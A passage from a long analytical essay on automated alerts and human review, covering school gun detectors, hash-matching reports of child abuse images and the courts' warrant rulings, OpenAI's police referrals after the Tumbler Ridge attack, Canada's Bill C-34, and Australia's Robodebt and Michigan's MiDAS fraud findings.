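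District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, ABC 17 News reported. An injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert did not properly disclose how much the system depends on distance, lighting, camera placement and a clear view of the weapon. Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras. It also points out that the same camera issued an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*.

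The alert about the officers suggests that the software could recognise a drawn gun from that camera. But nobody needed the alert, and correct detections of this kind make the 1% figure in Baltimore County hard to interpret. Omnilert's software detects visible guns, and its sensitivity to those may be high. Parents want to know what share of the guns that students bring to school it will find, and most of those presumably stay in a bag or under a coat until the student takes them out. The Nashville district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and bought a second detection system for its middle and high schools. "One system alone is not going to keep people safe," the district's spokesman told reporters, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

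### Does a false alert cost less than a missed gun?

After both false alerts, the people responsible said the system had worked. Baltimore County's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said Omnilert "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert conceded that the alert was a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said it was better to send the police than not to, and that school and police leaders would want an alert even if the reviewer had only "a fraction of a doubt".

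Part of this defence is sound. Raising an alert can be the right decision even if the alert turns out to be false, as when the shepherd boy shouts at a 10% chance of a wolf. It is reasonable to send an officer when a figure in camouflage seems to be aiming a rifle down a school corridor.

Sending the police whenever there is doubt is much harder to defend as a general policy. Suppose that 1% of the Baltimore County alerts that remain after the vendor's review need the police, which is slightly generous. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one in 100 of those would otherwise lead to a shooting and that police would arrive in time to prevent half of the shootings. If police answered every alert, they would prevent one shooting for every 20,000 responses, and 19,800 of those responses would be to people who posed no threat. If one in 10,000 of those encounters ended with an officer shooting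 someone, the policy would cause about two police shootings for each school shooting it prevented.

Different assumptions would give a better result, and preventing a massacre would outweigh frightening many students. But comparing a false alert with a missed gun omits the less harmful option of checking the alert first, which took the district's staff two minutes at Kenwood. People can die in two minutes once someone has started shooting, but police can drive to the school while reviewers look at the image, as long as someone can call them off.

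The harm from a false alert also depends on what officers know when they arrive. An officer who has heard that the reported rifle may be a clarinet can approach a student differently from one who expects a gunman. A month after the incident, Allen's family said he was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, warns that repeated false reports may also lead to alarm fatigue.

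Alaimo lists a superintendent, a school resource officer, a chief of police and a director of security as people who would rather have the alert. The public would blame them for a missed gun, but none of them is likely to be forced to kneel and handcuffed because of a false alert. At Lawton Chiles, the principal's letter asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy had told the officer he was unaware of how he was holding his clarinet.

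### Making a cancellation work

The Kenwood incident shows that a cancellation has to change the original alert everywhere it appears. A second message is not enough, because a worried principal will be looking at the first one. Alerts could instead contain only a link to a live page, where a cancellation would cover the picture even if someone had enlarged it. Screenshots would not update, so each image should carry a visible alert number that a police dispatcher can look up.

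The students' lawyers similarly propose that the dispatch system record cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Officers would also be told when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a status check when the resource officer called the precinct would have shown that the alert had been cancelled more than ten minutes earlier.

The cancellation also has to bind everyone who can call the police, including the principal, the resource officer and the precinct. Nobody may pass on a picture from a cancelled alert as if it were a new report, but a principal must still be free to report a gun she sees herself. The lawyers would allow someone to override a cancellation only if designated reviewers agreed.

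A wrong cancellation is more dangerous if it is binding. If the reviewers dismiss a real gun, the dismissal will reach every phone and dispatcher, and a principal who distrusts it will find it harder to get help. District staff who correctly decide against calling the police for more than 99% of alerts could easily get into the habit of cancelling them all. Before making their cancellations binding, a district should mix staged images of people with guns into their alerts and count how many of the staged alerts they cancel.

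## Technology companies' reports to the police

A school's gun alert concerns something visible on camera at that moment, while technology companies report people to the police for what they store or write online. The companies send millions of reports of suspected child sexual abuse images, some before any employee has opened the file. Reports that a chatbot user may be planning violence number in the hundreds, and trained staff read the conversation before sending one.

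### Matching a known image, judging a new one

US law requires a company that learns of an apparent offence involving child abuse images to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that forwards reports to police. The law does not require companies to search their users' files for such images. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for each later one, according to *Brief of Amicus Curiae Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability, Inc* (Schaerr, Jaffe and Miller, 2026), a privacy group's submission to the Supreme Court.

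*United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, describes how Google voluntarily searches users' uploads for child sexual abuse material. A trained employee first decides whether an image appears to meet the legal definition. Software then computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Google keeps the hash but, as far as the court could tell, not the image. When a user uploads a file, the software compares its hash with the stored list. If there is a match, Google reports the file to NCMEC, sometimes without having a reviewer open it first. The report discloses whether anyone viewed the file.

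With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a different fingerprint, so a user could avoid detection by slightly altering the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also detect slightly altered copies, as the Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2024) noted. But somebody has to set a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as a match.

Matching can only find images that somebody has already seen. Finding new ones requires a classifier, software that estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. The classifier has to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and a family's bath-time photograph from an abusive image.

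Suppose a service receives a billion images (all figures here are invented). Of these, 1,000 show abuse, and half of those 1,000 are copies of known images. A classifier that finds 90% of the abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000 will produce 900 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, a precision of 0.9%. A matching system that wrongly matches one image in a billion will find the 500 copies and make about one mistake. It will also miss all 500 new images, which may be the only evidence that somebody is abusing a child now.

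Matching can also go wrong because of errors in the list itself. If the first reviewer wrongly judged a legal photograph to be illegal, the software will report everyone who has a copy. Someone who checks only whether the hashes match will not notice the mistake, because the hashes do match.

The public does not know how often Google's system is wrong in practice. The trial court in the *Lowers* case called it "exceedingly reliable", but Thacker found no evidence in the record on how accurate the reviewers are or whether the software ever matches two different files. In that case, Google's software matched all 156 files in one account, and a reviewer opened 31 of them. All 31 appeared to show abuse. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 9%. If a random sample of 3,000 files gave the same result, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%, and a company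 that reports that many files could easily run this check.

### When no employee has opened the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a judge's warrant to open private files. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat the search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. Courts therefore have to decide whether comparing a file's hash with another hash counts as searching the file.

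In June 2015, Google's software matched four images that Luke Wilson had attached to emails. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the images. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then used descriptions of what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers found thousands more images on a thumb drive.

In *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the agent needed a warrant to open the images. Google's report gave him only a category for them, while opening them showed him exactly what they depicted. A Google employee had once viewed a supposedly identical picture in someone else's possession, but that did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own email. The court vacated his conviction, for which he had received an 11-year sentence. A California appeals court had already found the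 same search of the four images lawful.

The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026. The court held that Google had "simply used a computer" to spare one person from confirming what another had already concluded. Police could open the file because they were virtually certain to learn nothing significant beyond what the match had already revealed. *CA11*, a post on a search-and-seizure law blog, quotes the passage at length.

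This test makes a constitutional right depend partly on a detector's precision, which is a problem when nobody has published that precision. But better evidence would not settle the dispute. The courts that require a warrant object to opening a previously unopened private file, and they would presumably still object if the matching were perfect.

| Court | May police open a matched file without a warrant if no employee has viewed it? |
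|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (2018), Sixth Circuit (2020), Eleventh Circuit (2026), Wisconsin Supreme Court (2026) | Yes, the match counts as a private search |
| Seventh Circuit (2026) | Yes, if the user accepted terms of service that allow review and disclosure |
| Ninth Circuit (2021), Second Circuit (2024), Fourth Circuit (2026) | No |
| D.C. Circuit (2026) | Left undecided |

In the Wisconsin case, Snapchat's software matched a video of Michael Gasper's. Snapchat and NCMEC both relied on the match, and a state investigator was the first person to view the video, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Gasper has asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and the court's docket, *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026), lists it for the justices' conference of 28 September 2026.

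A second petition, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026), followed days later. It challenges the Seventh Circuit's decision that Adam Blocker gave up his rights in stored files by accepting a provider's terms of service. The petition relies on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held in June that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google. That ruling helps Blocker's argument about terms of service but does not decide whether a hash match is a private search, so for now the answer depends on where the case is heard.

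Few defendants gain much from winning the argument that investigators needed a warrant to open files. In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit held that a detective should have got a warrant before opening three files, but upheld the conviction because the evidence that mattered was found months later by other routes. The D.C. Circuit (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that an investigator had needed a warrant when he first viewed the files, but still allowed the evidence because a magistrate had later authorised the government to open them.

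The San Diego task force now gets a warrant whenever a company has not viewed the images it reports, according to testimony in Wilson's case. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, a warrant takes days or weeks to get, and evidence may be lost in that time. A company that skips its own review saves a little time but may delay the police by much more. The judge who issues the warrant checks the report before anyone opens the file, but sees only a description of how the software matched it, so would have trouble spotting a wrong match.

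Other steps can take longer than getting a warrant. Nico Lowers uploaded his files on 20 September 2019, and Google reported them three days later. NCMEC did not forward the report until 29 October, and sent it to the wrong county in Virginia because the location given for the internet address was wrong. The sheriff's office there left it unread until April 2020. The detective who eventually received it applied for a warrant on 27 May, eight months after the upload. Google's decision to leave 125 of the 156 files unopened caused almost none of that delay.

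### Tips that investigators cannot use

According to TechStory, NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, about two thirds of them (13.8 million) from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. NCMEC does not screen the reports before passing them on, so whatever the companies fail to filter out reaches investigators.

Agents of the Internet Crimes Against Children task force have complained that Meta's automated tools send them "junk", according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. One agent testified in New Mexico's trial against Meta that the tips his department received from the company had doubled from 2024 to 2025. Many lacked the images, videos or text he needed, and others did not describe a crime.

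A tip about something legal is a false alert, which a stricter threshold or a quick check by an employee would stop. A tip that lacks the crucial image may still be correct, and review would help only if the reviewer added the missing material. An officer can't act on either kind, but counting both as "junk" may make the detector look worse than it is.

The agent's evidence also doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. A recent law had expanded what platforms must report, and that alone could have doubled the volume. Officers suspect that Meta's AI flags too much so that the company can avoid penalties. This is plausible, but the agent was testifying in a state's case against Meta, and a count of tips in one department doesn't measure how many of Meta's reports were valid or usable. Measuring that would require taking a random sample of the reports and recording how many described a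 crime and how many contained enough information to investigate.

The C/(C + L) rule from the first section shows the company's incentive to report. If its software flags a real offence and it knowingly fails to report it, the company risks a fine of up to $850,000. A false report costs it almost nothing, because the police have to find out that the report is false. If sending a report costs the company $1, it should report anything with more than about a one in 850,000 chance of being an offence, which means practically everything its software flags.

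If an investigator spent ten minutes on each of Meta's 13.8 million reports, the work would occupy about 1,300 people full time. Having Meta employees look at each report for 30 seconds first would take about 64 people. Meta would actually need several times that many, since reports can contain many files and nobody should look at such images for eight hours a day. Even so, catching obvious mistakes at the company seems to take less work than leaving them to investigators, and it would also spare police in the western states many warrant applications.

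### Tumbler Ridge

Chatbot companies have a harder task, because a violent conversation is usually not a crime in itself and may be part of a novel someone is writing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has people read flagged conversations before it reports anyone to the police.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company searches for signs of harmful activity with software including classifiers, hash matching and AI models that reason about what a user has written. Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a smaller group for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

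In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that staff reviewed the account in June 2025 to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

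The detector in the Tumbler Ridge case issued an alert, unlike the gun detector at Antioch High School. But human reviewers did not pass the alert on to anyone who could have visited the user.

The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, and the fault could lie in the rule itself, which OpenAI has since loosened. Its staff no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before referring an account to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

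OpenAI's statement is weaker evidence for the new rule than it sounds, because the company wrote it after the attack, when it already knew which account mattered. Any sufficiently loose rule would have caught this user. To judge the new rule, we would also need to know how many other accounts it would have sent to the police, and how many of those users have harmed nobody.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which probably means before the attack, but she doesn't mention anyone going back over accounts that staff had banned under the stricter rule. When a hospital lowers an alarm threshold, a patient who is still in danger will set off the alarm at the next reading, but a banned user produces no further activity to check unless they open a second account and the company recognises them.

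This user opened a second account after being banned. OpenAI has software for finding banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had therefore caused the company to lose track of the user, who could still use ChatGPT.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have saved the eight victims. The call would have given officers eight months to act and perhaps a reason to review whatever else they knew about the person. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations, much as the gun-detection reviewers in Florida had only a picture of a boy with a clarinet.

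### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. Meta's reports to NCMEC averaged nearly 38,000 a day in 2024. The two companies are looking for different things, so the comparison is crude, but it gives an idea of how much a process with human review reduces the number of reports.

OpenAI said its referrals to police were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company disclosed little to support this. It did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters, and it gave no accuracy figure.

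It did link to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to the police, the farmer had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his son, who is eight, and about attacking officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

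Counting back 54 days puts his arrest at about 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter that the figure of 200 covers. More importantly, an arrest shows that police took the alert seriously, not that the alert was true. The farmer may have been about to kill a child, and if so the referral was worth a great many mistaken ones, but evidence of his intent has to come from something other than the chat that prompted the arrest.

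His lawyer also says that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether he had raised an idea himself or was answering a question, or whether the conversation had begun as fiction. The police are the last people who can override such an alert before an arrest, and they need the whole conversation to decide whether they should.

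OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not said whether the reports will include the number of referrals by country or how many proved justified.

### Should companies have to tell the police?

After Tumbler Ridge, an obvious proposal is to require companies by law to report threats to the police. Each company now sets its own threshold for reporting and can change it without telling anyone. The public learned about the June 2025 decision only because of the later attack. A company also has commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for informing on its users, and its reviewers will not live in the town where a missed attack takes place. A legal duty would apply the same rule to every chatbot, and a court or regulator could enforce it.

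The objection to such a duty is that it would flood the police with ambiguous chats. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will discuss and then carry out a serious attack this year. Its software flags 80% of those 50 and 0.1% of everyone else. That is 40 future attackers and about 500,000 other people, so about one flag in 12,500 is correct.

Suppose that reviewers pass on 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. The police would get 36 true reports and about 500 false ones, or one true report in 15. They could handle that workload, and a brief, careful visit to each person seems justified to me at that rate. Without the reviewers, the police would need half a million visits to find 40 people, and most forces would soon stop making them.

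A duty to report could effectively remove human review even if the law never mentioned reviewers. If the law punishes a company for withholding a report that turns out to matter, but not for sending a useless one, the reviewers' safest choice is to forward everything. NCMEC's experience gives some support for this worry, since after a law expanded what companies must report, Meta sent more of the tips that investigators complain about. The problem would be worse for chats, because an officer can usually tell whether a suspected abuse image is one by looking at it, but will often be no better able than the company's reviewer to judge an angry conversation.

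A narrower duty might avoid most of these problems. The law could require a report only when a trained person has concluded that someone's life is at serious risk, and punish companies for lacking a competent review process rather than for individual wrong guesses. It still would not have required a report on the June 2025 account if the reviewers had reached the same conclusion.

Canada's government has so far chosen not to impose a duty of either kind. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require three things of chatbot companies that bear on this problem:

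- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
- The company must take any further measures that later regulations require for such situations.
- It must tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances.

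Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria and no referrals could comply by saying so. The chatbot provisions do not require it to call the police. The power to make regulations looks broad enough for a government to add such a duty later, which is one reason the details are contentious. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill a good first step whose effect depends on those details, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). An opinion article in the Epoch Times on the bill's AI provisions argues that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to do more than the law requires, in ways that reduce users' privacy.

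The bill is not yet law, and its wording may still change. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and the House of Commons debated it for three days in October. The heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had testified before the committee by 5 December (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

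The compulsory interruption is an automated response without human review, and I think it is sensible. If it mistakenly stops a novelist's chat to offer a crisis line, the novelist loses a minute. Because a mistake does so little harm, the software can act on weak evidence, while a police referral needs much stronger evidence and a person to weigh it.

OpenAI may alert a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress. Human reviewers help decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI does not show the parent the conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to receive such alerts. The announcement mentions human reviewers only for the alerts to parents.

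### How would anyone know that a warning was right?

When a company reports a suspected abuse image, the evidence is in the file. Two people can review it independently, and an error can still be identified a year later. A company that predicts somebody will become violent has no such evidence at the time. The alert concerns an event that may never happen, and the company sends it to help prevent that event.

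If police visit a man after a referral and he has hurt nobody a year later, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have intended violence. The record is the same either way, so an alert that prevented violence looks like a false alarm. The sepsis studies had a related problem in the opposite direction, because an alert could prompt the orders that researchers then counted as proof of sepsis, making the alert look correct.

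Even a complete count of later attacks would reveal little in the short run. Suppose one in 100 of the people OpenAI refers would attack someone within a year if nobody intervened. We would expect two attackers among 200 people, but there is a 13% chance that there would be none, even if the police ignored every referral. A year without attacks after 200 referrals is therefore weak evidence that the referrals worked.

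Sensitivity is easier to estimate than precision. After each serious attack, investigators could ask the chatbot companies whether the attacker had an account, whether the software flagged it and what the reviewers decided. OpenAI checked its own records after the Tumbler Ridge attack and found the attacker's second account by name. Checking after every serious attack for several years would show how many attackers the software missed and how many the reviewers let through. The count would leave out attackers who used a false name or another company's chatbot, and attacks that a referral had prevented.

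No company could decently measure precision with a silent trial, because it would have to record that a user seemed about to kill someone and then wait to see what happened. OpenAI's archives contain something close to such a trial. Under the old rule, its staff reviewed accounts and banned some of them for violent content without telling the police. Researchers could check public court records to find out how many of those users later attacked somebody. The result would be imperfect, since the ban itself may have changed what people did, and many accounts have no reliable name attached. Checking up on thousands of people who have committed no crime would also intrude on their privacy.

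A quicker measure is what the police find when they follow up a referral. A weapon, a list of names or a message to a friend about the plan would be evidence independent of the chat, and officers could record within weeks whether they had found any. These records would separate referrals that had some other support from those that rested entirely on what a person typed to a chatbot. They would not prove that an attack was coming, and the referral of a determined attacker with nothing incriminating at home would count as a false alert.

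Bill C-34, as introduced, would make it hard for outside researchers to compare companies' warnings to the police with what happened afterwards. The new commission could order companies to open some of their data to accredited researchers, but the companies would be forbidden to include anything about the circumstances in which they notified the police. This rule protects criminal investigations, but it would leave only the company, the commission and the police able to make the comparison, and the bill does not require any of them to do so.

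## Debt and fraud notices issued without review

Between 2013 and 2019, government agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan let software demand money from people directly, whereas a company's report to the police affects no one until an officer acts on it. Payslips and employers' records could have shown whether the demands were correct, but the agencies mostly left the accused to find these records.

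### From a reason to look to a reason to charge

Australians on welfare report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office holds the totals that employers report for each worker. For years the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures, and compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific payment information. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, describes this procedure in an overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

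Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, a discrepancy alerted an officer, who investigated before anybody received a demand. Under Robodebt, the discrepancy became the basis for a debt. In 2015 the government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. After pilots in 2015, the department launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of discrepancies its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

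The department had lowered the threshold and removed the reviewer at the same time. Either change alone would reduce precision. Officers had also already reviewed the most promising files, which the commission thought had probably yielded most of the money.

### Dividing by 26

The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year, so the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights. The department called this income averaging.

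For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job and lawfully draw benefits for the second half. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
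| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due, on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due, on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates that the department overpaid this person by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10% penalty that the scheme added, the bill comes to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

Every figure in this calculation was correct, including the tax office's total and the recipient's own reports, but averaging is accurate only for people whose pay is steady. For people who work part of the year and claim benefits for the rest, it always overstates their income in the fortnights they claim, because those are the fortnights when they earn less than their average. Australia's Parliament had encouraged this kind of work, amending social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time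 and casual jobs, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

### How silence became a debt

The department did give people a chance to object. Its first letter asked them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they sent payslips that the department accepted, it used those. If they didn't reply, the software averaged the tax office's figure and raised a debt.

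Agreeing with the letter was also risky. Many people logged on, saw the correct total for their income that year and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the software would then spread that income across fortnights when they had earned nothing.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's conclusion that, on this evidence, 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The full system did no better, and by late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online process.

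People had ordinary reasons for not answering or for answering badly. The letters went to the addresses on file, which could be years out of date. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while its website said to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. People who did reach an officer were told to use the website.

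Under the previous system, the department had to establish a debt before claiming it, using its legal powers to demand records from employers. Recipients had no such powers, yet Robodebt required them to disprove the debt. Those who failed could lose part of their current benefits, a tax refund or money in the bank. The department also generated most of its orders to banks and the tax office automatically.

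Employees were still involved in the process but had little power over it. In January 2017, a whistleblower told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department publicly called the claims incorrect, but it also had to introduce a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

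### Why nobody stopped it for four years

Several people and bodies could have stopped Robodebt or at least exposed it. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change.

From 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, set aside some debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts from other evidence and went on averaging everyone else's. The department could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Each appeal therefore overrode the software for only one person, and only people who understood their debt well enough to challenge it could appeal.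 The notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials gave him a misleading account of the earlier legal advice, and he said in his April report that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but its advice stayed in draft.

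Two court cases eventually forced a change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. It then settled a case brought by a recipient named Amato. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income that a debt existed.

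The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. It referred no one for prosecution because the admissible evidence was not strong enough.

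Better human review of individual files would have caught many of the false debts, but it would not have stopped officials who knew about the legal problem from hiding it.

### What people got back

According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister when the Royal Commission reported, put the number of people affected higher, at 526,000 (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

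In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had repaid and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement, which a court approved in 2021, added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. That claim led to a second settlement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

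Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 if the government took money the person did not owe. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. An individual assessment can bring far more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. About 125,000 people have registered, SBS reports. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, says that fixed payments should be made by March 2027 and that individual ones will start in mid-2028. The company that financed the litigation has appealed over its payout after Beach awarded it A$35 million, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

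The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. Refunding a false debt like theirs with interest falls far short of making up for the harm.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency could find a claimant guilty of fraud through its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) without any employee looking at the case.

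In its 2019 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of this process. When MiDAS found a conflict with an employer's records, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many questionnaires went to accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. MiDAS treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The claimants also alleged that it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, which would be the same error as in the Australian system, on a smaller scale.

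A state auditor later found the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In a Guardian report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a lawyer said many people may not have realised they could appeal at all.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from the agency's own 2016 review of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone (Associated Press, 2017). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016), so the figure covers well under half of them. The agency finished reviewing the rest in August 2017, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results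 for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The computer-only cases that the agency reviewed last must have had a lower error rate, roughly 75%, to bring the average down from 93% to 85%.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a quarter, and the agency later learned that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. MiDAS may therefore have detected overpayments reasonably well, although the agency published no figure for that. It detected fraud very poorly, because payroll records can show that a form is wrong but not whether the person meant to cheat.

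That distinction cost people a lot of money because Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, the highest in the country according to GovTech. Someone overpaid by $1,000 could owe $5,000, including the repayment.

Involving an investigator seems to have helped, since the reversal rate was about half as high in those cases. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the ones it referred may have been stronger to begin with. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten findings were reversed on review. The section on missile alarms and aircraft covers how well people catch machine errors in general.

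Grant Bauserman's case shows that objecting did not always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had claimed benefits dishonestly and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but in June 2015, before resolving his protest, the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it reviewed the information he had sent, decided that he had been eligible all along and voided its findings. The Michigan Supreme Court described these events in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), where it held that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard.

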